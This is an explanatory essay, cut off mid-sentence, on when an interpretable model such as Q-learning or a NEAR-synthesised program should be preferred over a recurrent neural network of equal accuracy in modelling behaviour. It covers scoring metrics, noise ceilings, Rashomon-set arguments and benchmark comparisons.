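# When equal accuracy justifies choosing an interpretable model over a recurrent neural network

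## The models being compared and the scores they receive

Psychologists and neuroscientists often study learning with computational models, which are sets of equations that take in what a person or an animal has experienced so far and return a probability for each thing it might do next. For a long time, researchers usually wrote a theory of how rewards change preferences as two or three equations, fitted the few free parameters to recorded choices, and interpreted the result. More recently, they have also trained recurrent neural networks (RNNs) on the same data. An RNN carries an internal state from one time step to the next and builds in far fewer assumptions about how the behaviour arises.

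Many papers now compare an interpretable model with a recurrent neural network (RNN), using the RNN's score as the baseline. An interpretable model has parts, such as a learning rate or an if-then rule, that a person can read and relate to a stated process. It often ties with the RNN or loses by a few points, and the researchers recommend it anyway. Judging that recommendation requires knowing what the models compute and what the scores measure.

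### A task and a two-parameter model

Suppose a person chooses between two options, A and B, 150 times, and each choice is either rewarded or not. One option is rewarded more often, but the person does not know which, and the better option may change without warning. Before each trial, a model of this person must give the probability that they will choose A. This type of task is called a two-armed bandit, and Wilson and Collins (2019) use one to teach beginners in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*. A length of 150 trials is realistic, since the three human datasets that Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) analysed in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* have 150 to 200 trials per participant.

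The usual small model for the task is Q-learning. It keeps one number per option, Q(A) and Q(B), which stands for how much reward the person expects there. After a choice of A that brings reward r (1 or 0), the value of A changes:

new Q(A) = Q(A) + α · [r − Q(A)]

The bracket holds the prediction error, the difference between what came and what the person expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves towards the outcome. In the standard version the value of the unchosen option stays where it was. A second equation, the softmax, turns the two values into a probability:

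P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [Q(A) − Q(B)]))

The inverse temperature, β, sets how strongly the difference in value affects the choice. At β = 0 both options are equally likely, and at a very large β the higher-valued option is almost always chosen.

With α = 0.3, β = 3, Q(A) = 0.5 and Q(B) = 0.4, the softmax gives P(A) = 0.574. If the person chooses A and receives a reward, the prediction error is 0.5, so Q(A) rises by 0.3 × 0.5 to 0.65 and P(A) rises to 0.679 for the next trial. Without the reward, Q(A) would drop to 0.35 and P(A) to 0.463. The whole model is this calculation repeated 150 times. It has two fixed parameters, α and β, and two dynamical variables, Q(A) and Q(B), which change from trial to trial.

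### The recurrent network

An RNN for the same task has the same inputs and outputs. The network in *Models that learn how humans learn* (Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019) takes the previous action and the previous reward as inputs, passes them through a layer of long short-term memory (LSTM) cells, and uses a softmax to give the probability of each of the two actions. The LSTM is one of the two common gated designs. The other, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), is a little simpler.

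In rough outline, each unit of a GRU holds one number, its state. On every trial, the network computes a candidate for the new state from the latest input and the old state. A reset gate, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. The new state is the old state times an update gate, also between 0 and 1, plus the candidate times one minus the update gate.

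The Q-learning update is also a weighted average of old and new, since it can be rearranged as (1 − α) times the old value plus α times the reward. In Q-learning α is constant, but a GRU recomputes its gates on every trial from the input and the current state. It can therefore represent a learning rate that depends on how strong the current preference is. Ji-An and colleagues found a pattern like this in a one-unit network fitted to one monkey's choices.

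Even a small GRU has many more parameters than the classical models. With three inputs, the recurrent layer has 42 weights and biases in a two-unit GRU and 1,500 in a twenty-unit GRU, not counting the output weights. Ji-An and colleagues give a range of 40 to 80 parameters for their one- and two-unit networks, compared with 2 to 10 for the classical models. Yet a two-unit GRU has only two dynamical variables, the same number as the Q-learning model above. Ji-An and colleagues chose to compare models with equal numbers of dynamical variables, even though their parameter counts differed.

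The two families also overlap. *Excessive Flexibility?* (Katahira, 2025) discusses a variant called forgetting Q-learning, in which the value of the unchosen option shrinks by the factor 1 − α on every trial. Both values then decay at the same rate, and the softmax depends only on their difference, D = Q(A) − Q(B). After each trial, the new D equals (1 − α) · D, plus α if A was chosen and rewarded, or minus α if B was chosen and rewarded. This is a recurrent network with one linear unit, so fitting that network is the same as fitting the learning model.

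### Why one method can fit both

Fitting a model means finding the parameter values that make the recorded choices most probable. Networks have too many parameters to fit by trying out combinations, so researchers use gradient descent. They compute how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly, move all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeat. This method needs a differentiable model, one whose output changes smoothly with its parameters.

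Q-learning can be fitted by gradient-based search. In the example, suppose the person chooses A again on the trial where the model gave that choice a probability of 0.679. If α had been 0.31 instead of 0.30, the probability would have been 0.682, a slightly better prediction, so this trial alone is evidence for raising α. Summed over all trials, such adjustments lead to the best-fitting α and β. Wilson and Collins recommend gradient-based search for models of this kind, but they warn that it can settle on values that are only locally best and advise restarting it from several random points.

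A rule such as "leave an option after two losses in a row" is just as readable but does not qualify. The number of losses can change from two to three but not to 2.01, so there is no gradient to follow. A researcher has to search for the best rule of that form without gradients.

*Fully data-driven but interpretable human behavioural modelling with differentiable discrete choice model* (Makinoshima, Mitomi and colleagues, 2024) trains a small neural network that can be read as a formula. The network, which is feedforward rather than recurrent, takes the logarithm of each input, forms weighted sums, applies the exponential, and forms weighted sums again. Because the exponential turns w · ln x into x to the power w, the trained weights are the exponents and coefficients of an ordinary formula. Applied to 9,036 recorded choices between train, car and a proposed high-speed line called Swissmetro,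 the method produced terms such as the car's travel time divided by its cost. It correctly predicted 67.6% of 1,800 choices kept out of the fitting, compared with 64.3% for a formula designed by experts. Some of its other terms, such as the product of two costs divided by the product of two travel times, can be written down but are hard to interpret.

### Four scores

Accuracy, the score in that last comparison, is the share of cases in which the option with the highest predicted probability occurred. It is easy to understand but discards much of the information in the predictions, since a probability of 0.51 counts the same as one of 0.99.

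The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average, over trials, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Lower values are better. In the worked example, the model gave the first choice of A a probability of 0.574, so that trial scores 0.554. If the person then repeats A, which has probability 0.679, the second trial scores 0.387. If they switch to B, which has probability 0.321, it scores 1.137. On a two-option task, a model that gives each option 0.5 on every trial scores 0.693. Gradient descent also lowers NLL during fitting, where it is usually called cross-entropy if the model is a network. Makinoshima and colleagues report total log-likelihoods of −1326.8 for their model and −1434.7 for the experts' formula. Dividing these by 1,800 choices and reversing the sign gives NLLs of 0.737 and 0.797, compared with 1.099 for equal odds on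 three options.

Two further scores are common when the outcome is a label rather than a choice. One is F1, which suits rare events. Suppose a mouse grooms in 50 of 1,000 video frames. A model that never predicts grooming is 95% accurate but misses every grooming frame. Another model flags 60 frames, of which 40 are right, so its precision is 40/60 and its recall is 40/50. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.73 for this model and zero for the first.

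AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold for a positive prediction changes. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn positive case (such as a student's correct answer) received a higher predicted probability than a randomly drawn negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so a model whose probabilities are all far too high can still have an excellent AUC.

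### Data kept out of the fitting

These scores mean little when calculated on the data used to fit the parameters. Wilson and Collins describe the extreme case of a "model" with one parameter per choice, each equal to what the person did, which fits perfectly and predicts nothing. A network with hundreds of weights can overfit in a similar way, though less completely. Researchers therefore score models on held-out data, meaning trials or participants not used for fitting. The gap between two models is the difference between their held-out scores. The older method penalizes a model for each parameter, but Katahira notes that this does not carry over to networks, because the number of weights is a poor guide to a network's flexibility.

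Cross-validation makes better use of limited data by testing on each part in turn. Ji-An and colleagues cut each record in their animal data into blocks of about 150 trials and divided the blocks into ten folds. They used one fold for testing, eight to fit the parameters, and the last to make choices such as when to stop training. They then rotated the roles and averaged the ten test scores.

What a held-out score measures depends on how the data are split. Ji-An and colleagues split by trial in a human task with 160 trials, drawing 120 at random for training, 20 for validation and 20 for testing. The model still receives the whole sequence as input, but only the training trials count towards its error during training. A test choice can therefore appear in the input for later trials, but never as a training target, and a check on artificial choices found no leak. The resulting score measures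 how well the model predicts other choices by the people whose data it was trained on.

Splitting by participant is a harder test because the model must predict people whose data were not used to fit it. A Q-learning model must then use the same α and β for everyone, while an RNN can adjust its state to a new person's habits during the session. When participants complete several independent sessions, a researcher can also fit on one session and test on another, which lets each person keep their own α and β. Katahira observes that such designs are still relatively rare. The ranking of two models can change with the split, so models that tie under one split may not tie under another.

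### The ceiling

In a simpler version of the two-option example, the person picks A with probability 0.7 on every trial, whatever has happened before. Many models reach 70% accuracy, but none can expect to exceed it, because the best any model can do is predict A every time.

| Probability the model gives to A | Expected accuracy | Expected NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 70% | 0.658 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 0.611 |
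| 0.95 | 70% | 0.935 |

The NLL in the middle row is −(0.7 · ln 0.7 + 0.3 · ln 0.3), and the other rows put the model's own probabilities inside the logarithms. All three models predict A on every trial, so their accuracy is identical, but only the middle one matches the person's probability of choosing A. The model that gives A a probability of 0.95 does worse on NLL than a coin flip, which would score 0.693. Over 150 trials, even the small gap between 0.611 and 0.658 makes a typical run of choices about 1,200 times more probable under the model that gives 0.70 than under the one that gives 0.55. AUC doesn't distinguish the models either, because each gives every trial the same probability and so has an AUC of 0.5. A paper that reports only a tie in accuracy therefore leaves open whether the models also tied on NLL.

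The entropy of this person's choices is 0.611, and no model's expected NLL can be lower. This limit is called the noise ceiling, and it exists because behaviour is partly random. Ma and Peters (2020) state the general rule in *A neural network walks into a lab*, that a model's log-likelihood cannot exceed the negative entropy of the data. Accuracy has a similar ceiling. When Makinoshima and colleagues generated artificial choices from a known formula, the formula itself predicted only 89.2% of the test choices. Their fitted model predicted 89.0%, so it had almost no room to improve.

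Nobody knows the formula behind real people's choices. In principle, one could estimate the entropy by putting a person in the same situation many times and counting the choices, but in a learning task the situation includes everything that has happened so far, and no history of eighty trials occurs twice. The recurrent baseline therefore has a second use. Ma and Peters propose that a network trained on a large enough behavioural dataset can stand in for the ceiling, so that a small model's distance from the network approximates its distance from the best possible score. But a network trained on too little data scores below the true ceiling, and a small model that matches it may still miss a good deal that could be explained.

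The gap between chance and the best achievable score varies a lot between datasets. Katahira scored six learning models and an RNN by normalised likelihood, a per-trial probability for the choices people made, on which coin flipping gets 0.50. Scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.56 in an online experiment with 143 participants, and from 0.60 to 0.63 in a laboratory experiment with nearly the same design and 20 participants. Katahira suspects that some of the online participants were not paying attention. In both experiments, the whole spread between a plain Q-learning model and a neural network was only 0.02 or 0.03, and it is hard to judge whether a difference of 0.01 is large or small without some idea of how far above chance a model could score.

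A tie has several possible causes. Both models may have reached the ceiling, or both may fall short of it by the same amount for different reasons. The score may also be too coarse, or the test set too small, to separate them. Parity means that the gap has been shown to lie within a margin fixed in advance, so the lack of a statistically significant gap is not enough to establish it. A small loss for the interpretable model is harder to judge than a tie, because some other advantage has to make up for it. Ma and Peters accept that greater interpretability could outweigh a slightly worse fit. They add that how much fit to give up for interpretability depends on what each researcher values in a model, and they ask researchers to state how much they would accept.

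## The view that a near-tie should go to the simpler model

Some computer scientists think researchers rarely have to give up accuracy for interpretability. They believe most noisy datasets have a model that is both simple and accurate, even if no one has found it yet. They therefore expect a readable model to come within a point or two of a neural network's accuracy, and they do not think so small a gap justifies the network's extra complexity.

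Cynthia Rudin of Duke University is the best-known defender of this position. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that there is "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability". They concede that accuracy almost always suffers when a model has to be extremely small. This matters for psychology because a learning model with two parameters is extremely small.

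Part of the case for the simpler model comes from practice. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) recalls trying to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' notes and cable records dating back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. But the power engineers could read the logistic regression. Their comments exposed faults in the data and led the team to redefine the problem, and the predictions improved. A comparison on a fixed test set doesn't measure this benefit, because nobody corrects the data between models.

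The rest of the case is a mathematical argument that simple, accurate models should exist in the first place.

### Many good models, some of them simple

The statistician Leo Breiman pointed out in 2001 that a dataset often admits many different models with nearly the same error. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four people give conflicting accounts of one crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the observation into a definition. Take a class of models F, a loss L (the average error on the training data) and a tolerance θ. If f* is the best model in the class, then

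Rashomon set = all models f in F with L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the whole class. A ratio of 0.01 means that one model in a hundred is nearly as good as the best.

Interpretable models did about as well as black-box models on a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, where the task is to predict from a credit history whether a borrower will default. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports test accuracies of 69.7% for a random forest, 72.2% for an eight-layer neural network, 72.3% for boosted trees and 73.8% for an additive model that a person can read. A single decision tree with seven leaves reaches about 72%. FICO had released the data for a competition to explain black-box models, and the organisers believed that no accurate interpretable model existed.

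Semenova and colleagues begin with an artificial case to explain why a simple model might be among the good ones. Suppose a class holds 100,000 complex models, of which 1% are good, and the simple models are a random sample of that class. If there are 526 simple models, the probability that none of them is good is about 0.99 to the power 526, or half a percent. If 5% of the class is good, 104 simple models are enough to give about the same probability.

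Real simple models are not random samples, so the main argument relies on the distance between simple and complex models rather than on chance. It requires the simple class to approximate the complex one, so that every good complex model has a simple model within some small distance δ. It also requires the loss to be smooth, so that models with similar predictions have similar losses.

In the two-option task, the distance between the two models' predictions can be measured in log-odds. Q-learning gives the log-odds of choosing A as β · [Q(A) − Q(B)], and a recurrent network's output can also be converted to log-odds. Changing the log-odds on a trial changes that trial's NLL by at most the same amount. A learning model that stays within 0.02 of the network's log-odds on every trial therefore has an NLL per trial at most 0.02 higher than the network's.

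If each model is a point, a ball of radius δ can be drawn around a good complex model so that it contains only good models. By the first condition, the ball contains a simple model, which must therefore be good. Many such balls fit inside a large Rashomon set without overlapping, and each contains a different simple model, so a set with room for ten balls holds at least ten simple, accurate models. A larger set also has room for larger balls, so a cruder simple class can meet the first condition.

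The argument depends mostly on that condition. The best complex model is in the set, so it too has a simple neighbour, whose extra loss is small even if there are few other good models. The size of the set mainly determines how many simple models qualify and how easy they are to find.

Semenova and colleagues tested the idea on 38 tabular datasets, where each row is a separate case and each column a meaningful feature. They estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees of depth seven, with a tolerance of five percentage points of error. Wherever the ratio was large, five standard algorithms, from logistic regression to random forests, scored within about five points of one another. But the algorithms also tied on some datasets where the measured ratio was small, so a tie between a simple and a complex model suggests that the Rashomon set is large but doesn't prove it.

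Their "large" ratios were also only about 10⁻³⁷ percent, so finding a good tree by random sampling would take more than 10³⁹ draws. The random-sample example does not apply to such cases, where whether the simple class contains a good model depends entirely on how well that class approximates the complex one. The set of good models is also hard to measure. When researchers collect good models by training many times, as in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), they get only those that their training procedure reaches.

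### Why noisy outcomes enlarge the set

Rudin divides prediction problems into noisy and non-noisy ones. In a noisy problem, the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, as when two people with identical records differ in whether they repay a loan. In a non-noisy problem, the inputs determine the outcome, as when a photograph shows whether a chair is present. Rudin accepts that large neural networks do better on non-noisy problems but argues that they have gained almost nothing on noisy ones. Predicting choices in a bandit task is clearly a noisy problem.

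A short calculation shows why noise brings models closer together. Suppose that a model is wrong on a fraction e of cases, and that each label then flips with probability ρ. The model's expected error becomes

ρ + (1 − 2ρ) · e

With ρ = 0.2, a 10% error rate rises to 26% and an 18% error rate rises to 30.8%, so the gap between the two models shrinks from 8 percentage points to 4.8. If the tolerance is five points, the weaker model is now in the Rashomon set, even though neither model has changed.

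*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a longer route, one that depends on the analyst's decisions. Noise makes the loss vary more from case to case; for the model with 10% error, the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19. The training score then predicts the test score less well, and a flexible model can fit the flipped labels. An analyst who cross-validates sees this and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees. In the simpler class a larger fraction of models are good, because adding depth creates bad trees faster than good ones. The ball argument then suggests that an even simpler model may do just as well.

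They support most steps of this route with experiments. When they added label noise to four real datasets, cross-validation picked shallower trees. The Rashomon ratio fell as models became more complex on all 19 datasets for which they computed it. Flipping up to a quarter of the labels in 12 datasets increased the number of good trees on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger sets of good models rests mostly on experiments rather than tight bounds. Most of their work also uses plain classification error, and they do not know how far it extends to losses that depend on how wrong a prediction is, as NLL does.

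By the same calculation, noise shrinks the difference in accuracy between a right and a wrong account of behaviour, so the data that make near-ties common also make them less informative about the underlying process.

### Where the argument stops

The approximation condition can easily fail for behaviour that depends on long memory. Suppose a person reacts strongly to the latest outcome but also returns to an option because it paid off twenty trials ago. In forgetting Q-learning with α = 0.3, an outcome keeps 70% of its influence from each trial to the next, so after twenty trials less than 0.1% is left. Lowering α to 0.05 leaves 36%, but then the outcomes in between also keep most of their influence, and the latest one hardly stands out. No single learning rate produces both habits. An LSTM can produce both because it can hold one event in its state while other parts of the state keep changing.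 Every learning model in this class is therefore far from the good networks, however many there are. Adding a second, slower value for each option might bring the simple model close enough, so whether the condition holds depends on which simple class the researcher has in mind.

The theorems also assume that the data points are drawn independently from one distribution. That is reasonable for loan applicants but false for the trials of a learning session, where each choice depends on the earlier ones. Treating whole participants as the data points makes the guarantees very loose. In one of Semenova, Rudin and Parr's theorems, the bound on the simple model's error includes a sampling term, which for error rates equals √(ln(1/ε) / 2n), where n is the number of data points and ε is the chance that the bound fails. With ε = 0.05, the term is 0.10 for the 143 participants of Katahira's online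 experiment and 0.27 for the 20 participants of the laboratory experiment. Psychologists often compare models that differ by a few hundredths, which is less than either value.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) varies smoothly between models if the distance between them is measured in log-odds, but accuracy does not. Changing a predicted probability from 0.501 to 0.499 reverses the prediction, so two nearly identical models can have different accuracies.

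The Rashomon set can be tiny when there is no noise. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues give the example of labels that a complicated function produces without any randomness. They add that the same applies when approximating a trained model with a simpler one, because the trained model's outputs are such labels. A researcher who fits a small model to a network's predictions, rather than to the participants' choices, should therefore expect a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity.

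Even where all the conditions hold, the result is only that some simple model is accurate, and it may not be the one in a given paper. Rudin makes this point against Breiman, who found that decision trees predict less well than forests. Breiman had built the trees with an algorithm called CART, which chooses one split at a time and never optimises the whole tree, so it did not find the better trees that existed. There could likewise be better simple models than the learning model a psychologist wrote down twenty years ago. The theory is therefore a reason to search for a better simple model before settling for the first one or giving up on simplicity.

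### NEAR, a search for short programs

Shah, Zhan and colleagues (2020) introduced an influential search of this kind, called NEAR (neural admissible relaxation), in *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics*. NEAR searches for a short program that labels behaviour, for example one that determines whether one mouse is sniffing another in each frame of a video. The program's inputs are measurements that tracking software takes from the video, such as the animals' positions and speeds and the distance between them.

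The programs are written in a small language. Its basic functions are weighted sums of a few related measurements plus a constant, so one function may use only distances and another only accelerations. Programs can add and multiply the results or average them over a sliding window. The map operation applies a function to each frame separately. The fold operation runs through the sequence and carries a result forward, much as a recurrent network carries its state. The mapprefix operation gives an output for each frame based on the sequence up to that frame.

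The language also has an if-then-else. An ordinary one is not differentiable, so Shah and colleagues replaced it with a smooth blend:

if c > 0 then a else b  becomes  σ(β · c) · a + (1 − σ(β · c)) · b

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when its input is zero. This β is a fixed setting, unrelated to the inverse temperature of a learning model. When β is very large, σ is close to 0 or 1 and the expression acts like an ordinary rule. When β is close to 0, σ stays near 0.5 and the program always averages the two branches. Shah and colleagues mistakenly write that the ordinary rule appears as β goes to 0, but under their formula it appears as β becomes very large. They set β to 1 in all their experiments.

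Because of this blend, every program in the language is differentiable, and gradient descent can fit its weights. Finding the structure of the program is harder. NEAR looks for the program with the lowest value of

structural cost + prediction error

where the structural cost adds up a price for each grammar rule that the program uses. If a rule costs 0.01, another rule is worth including only if it lowers the error by more than 0.01. This is an explicit rate of exchange between simplicity and accuracy, of the kind that Ma and Peters ask researchers to state. In a variant, Shah and colleagues multiply the structural cost by a factor λ, so that a larger λ buys a simpler program at the price of more errors.

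The number of possible structures grows so quickly with the length of the program that nobody can fit them all. The search starts from an empty program and fills it in step by step. An early stage might be "for each frame, if [blank] then [blank] else [blank]". To estimate how good the finished program could be before filling in the blanks, NEAR puts a small neural network into each one and trains the whole program. A flexible enough network can imitate anything that might go into its blank, so the trained program's error is roughly the lowest that any completion could reach. Adding the penalty for the rules used so far gives an optimistic estimate of the finished program's total error and penalty.

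Shah and colleagues combined this estimate with two standard search methods, A* and IDS-BB. A* extends the unfinished program with the lowest estimate and stops when a finished program has the lowest value. IDS-BB explores some programs in depth early on, then discards any unfinished program whose estimate is worse than the value of the best finished program. If the estimates are never too high, both methods find the best program in the language.

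In practice the guarantee is weak. Mell, Zdancewic and Bastani (2024), in *Optimal Program Synthesis via Abstract Interpretation*, point out that it requires very large networks and perfect training, and that neither usually holds. For the mouse tasks, Shah and colleagues used networks of 6 to 15 units, trained them for six passes through the data and kept at most eight unfinished programs at a time during the search. They acknowledge that such shortcuts can discard the best program, so their results may understate how well a short program can perform.

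### How close the programs came

Shah and colleagues ran NEAR on three datasets. CRIM13 contains recordings of pairs of mice, with 19 measurements per frame and labels from behaviour experts. They used it for two tasks, detecting sniffing and detecting frames the experts had labelled "other" because they showed no behaviour of interest. The second dataset contains recordings of pairs of fruit flies, and the task is to assign each short recording to one of seven actions. The third tracks professional basketball players, and the task is to identify who has the ball. The recurrent baseline was an LSTM with one layer of 64 to 100 units. Each score is an average over three runs.

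| Task | A*-NEAR accuracy / F1 | IDS-BB-NEAR accuracy / F1 | LSTM accuracy / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice, sniffing | .821 / .369 | .829 / .446 | .889 / .481 |
| Mice, "other" | .706 / .764 | .729 / .768 | .756 / .785 |
| Flies, seven actions | .872 / .885 | .876 / .892 | .963 / .964 |
| Basketball, ball-handler | .906 / .918 | .889 / .903 | .945 / .950 |

The LSTM has the highest score in every row. Shah and colleagues still call their programs "comparable" to the network and report a drop in F1 of at most 10%. That figure is correct if one takes the better of the two searches for each task, but not for A*-NEAR on sniffing, where F1 falls 23%, from .481 to .369.

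"Comparable" fairly describes the results on the "other" task, where the better program makes 27.1 errors per hundred frames and the LSTM makes 24.4. The word is hard to defend for the flies, where the better program is wrong on 12.4% of the recordings, more than three times the LSTM's 3.7%. Variation between the three runs does not explain the difference, since A*-NEAR's accuracy on the flies was .091 below the LSTM's, with standard deviations of only .003 for A*-NEAR and .006 for the LSTM. Under the five-point tolerance that Semenova, Rudin and Parr used for their Rashomon sets, the best programs nearly tie with the LSTM on the "other" and basketball tasks but not on the flies or on sniffing.

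This pattern is roughly what we would expect from Rudin's distinction. The LSTM's 96% on the flies suggests that the measurements almost determine the label, and the theory helps least in that case. On the "other" task, even the LSTM mislabels a quarter of the frames, and the program does nearly as well. But four tasks are too few to establish a trend, and a weak network can have a high error rate even when the labels contain no noise.

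For sniffing, the ranking of the methods depends on the score used. Shah and colleagues also tried plain enumeration, which tests programs in order of complexity without guidance. It reached an accuracy of .851, higher than either version of NEAR, but an F1 of only .221. They had good reason to prefer F1, since sniffing is uncommon. IDS-BB-NEAR's F1 of .446 is close to the LSTM's .481, and the difference is smaller than the standard deviation of .056 between NEAR's runs.

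But models with similar F1 scores can make different mixes of errors. F1 equals 2H / (2H + E), where H is the share of frames that a model correctly labels as sniffing and E is the share it mislabels. E is one minus the accuracy, so one can estimate H from the published F1 and accuracy, but only roughly, because those scores are averages.

| Model, sniffing task | Correct sniffing labels, % of frames | Errors, % of frames |
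|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | 2 | 15 |
| IDS-BB-NEAR | 7 | 17 |
| LSTM | 5 | 11 |

The NEAR program detects somewhat more of the sniffing than the LSTM does, but it also produces many more false alarms. Overall, it labels about nine more frames in every hundred as sniffing. A biologist measuring how much time mice spend sniffing would therefore get clearly different answers from the two models, even though their F1 scores are nearly equal.

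### A program one can read and a program that scores well

The argument for preferring a near-tied program assumes that the program with the good score is also the readable one. Shah and colleagues printed two programs for detecting sniffing that test this assumption. They obtained the simpler one by setting λ to 8. It has depth 2, meaning two nested levels of operations, and it averages a weighted sum of the mice's positions over the last ten frames. It classifies the resident mouse as sniffing if the intruder is near the right side of the cage and both animals are near the bottom. This rule is easy to understand, but it reflects where in the cage sniffing tended to happen and has almost nothing to do with sniffing itself. The program's F1 is 0.22, less than half of the LSTM's 0.48.

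The other program, with λ at 1, has depth 8 and an F1 of 0.46. It adds a score for position to the result of an if-then-else. The condition combines velocity and distance, one branch is a weighted sum of velocities, and the other is a weighted sum of distances. Shah and colleagues read it as using the mice's velocity when they are close together and not moving fast, and the distance between them otherwise. They admit that it is harder to interpret than the short program. So only the less readable program nearly ties with the network, and the short one scores far lower. Rudin, Chen and colleagues' concession about extremely small models fully applies here.

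A third sniffing program has an accuracy of 0.87, against 0.89 for the LSTM, and Shah and colleagues explain it in two sentences: if the mice are close together, the label is sniffing; otherwise, it is sniffing if their accelerations are similar. They do not report its F1, which could be poor despite the high accuracy, as it was for the enumerated program.

The explanation also treats the smooth conditional as a strict rule, "if the mice are close," whereas the scored program blends two formulas in proportions that change slowly with distance. The condition is 0.0217 times the distance minus 0.2785. At a distance of zero, with β = 1, the sigmoid gives 0.43, so the formula meant for mice that are apart still gets 43% of the weight when the mice are as close as they can be.

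Converting the blend into a true rule after training would probably change its score. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and colleagues, 2025) studies this step in a different kind of model, a network whose units act as soft versions of "and" and "or". The usual way of converting such units into strict logic lowers performance. In one of the paper's examples, the best single rule gives a different answer from the original unit for some inputs, and reproducing the unit exactly takes three rules. The paper's method splits units in this way and loses much less performance, but it produces a longer list of rules. A fair comparison with a recurrent network should therefore use the score of the program that people will read.

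None of this shows whether biologists learn more from a program than from a network, a question Shah and colleagues left to future work. *Interpreting Expert Annotation Differences in Animal Behavior* (2021) later used NEAR to fit programs to expert annotators' labels and treated each program as a description of an annotator's style. Because the programs are readable, one can compare them to see where two annotators differ.

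### Program searches since NEAR

Mell and colleagues removed the weakest part of the method, the neural estimate. Their search evaluates whole ranges of numbers at once. Suppose the mice are 101 units apart and not sniffing in one training frame, and 65 units apart and sniffing in another. A program of the form "sniffing if the distance is at most t" labels both frames as not sniffing for every t between 0 and 50, so its accuracy is one half. For every t between 75 and 100, it labels both correctly. The search can therefore discard the first range and accept the second without trying individual values of t. With NEAR's language and the mouse data, this approach yields programs that are provably the best available, and it can optimise F1 directly, which gradient descent cannot. The proof covers only the examples used for fitting, so a program that is optimal on them can still do worse on new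 videos.

With CART, the search caused part of the gap to the LSTM on the training data. A guarantee of this kind rules out that cause, so any remaining gap must come from the language or from the simplicity that the researcher required.

Other groups use language models to do the search. In *DiSciPLE* (2025), a language model proposes and recombines programs for scientific problems that involve images, using its general knowledge of the quantity being predicted to suggest plausible structures. The problem of the right-hand side of the cage remains with any search method. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) deals directly with this problem, in which many programs can fit the same examples and the search may return one the user didn't want. Its method is to ask the user further questions until the unintended programs are ruled out. A researcher who studies behaviour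 can do something similar by choosing new test cases, such as videos in which the mice sniff on the left.

The view that a near-tie should go to the simpler model now also guides work on strategic behaviour. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites code with a language model and keeps the versions that score well, to find short Python programs that predict how people and language models play repeated rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The paper analyses the simplest programs that still fit well rather than the best-fitting ones, citing Occam's razor. It treats these programs as hypotheses that have passed a test of prediction, and does not claim that they are the true mechanism of anyone's play.

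## The view that the better predictor should set the standard

Breiman (2001) drew a different lesson from the Rashomon effect. If many readable models fit the same data about equally well but suggest different explanations, a researcher who picks one has little reason to believe its explanation. In *Statistical Modeling*, he advised statisticians to find the most accurate predictor first, whatever its form, and then try to understand why it works. Some psychologists now follow similar advice by training a neural network on people's choices and comparing a theory's score with the network's to estimate how much the theory has left to explain.

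### Conclusions about the wrong model

Breiman pictured nature as a closed box that turns inputs into outcomes. A statistician builds a model of that box, fits it to the data and draws conclusions from its parameters. Breiman objected that these conclusions "are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". They apply to nature only to the extent that the model imitates it, and the obvious way to check is to compare the model's predictions with nature's outcomes on new inputs. A model that predicts poorly fails this check, even if its parameters are easy to interpret.

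Standard goodness-of-fit tests often miss such failures. When Breiman simulated data with seven inputs and a controlled amount of nonlinearity, they did not reject a linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme.

Breiman's example uses data on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 measurements for each. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression lowers it to 17.4%, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many partly random decision trees, lowers it to 12.3%. To find out which measurements the forest relied on, Breiman shuffled the values of one measurement at a time and recorded how much the error rose. It rose most for measurements 12 and 17, which were highly correlated. A forest using either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%.

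The largest standardised coefficients in the logistic regression belonged to different measurements, 7 and 11. A logistic regression that used only those two had an error of 22.9%, worse than predicting that everyone survives, so anyone who relied on the interpretable model to decide which measurements to study would have chosen the wrong ones.

Breiman then ran a logistic regression on measurement 12 alone, and its error was 15.7%, lower than with all 19 measurements. The forest had therefore helped him find a simpler and more accurate regression. The evidence is thin, since the gap between the forest and the full regression amounts to about eight patients. But using a complex model to find a better simple one does not depend on Breiman's general claim that accurate models have to be complex, which Rudin disputes.

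The argument applies only when one model predicts worse than another, because accuracy cannot decide between models that predict equally well. For example, Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions. Their test errors were about equal, yet each gave a different picture of the data.

### Choices that Q-learning could not produce

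In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli and colleagues applied similar reasoning to the two-option task. They tested 34 healthy people, 34 with depression and 33 with bipolar disorder. Participants pressed a left or right button to earn chocolates or crackers in 12 blocks of 40 seconds, and averaged more than 1,200 trials each. The better button paid off with a probability between 0.08 and 0.25, depending on the block, and the other with a probability of 0.05.

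The LSTM competed with four simpler models:

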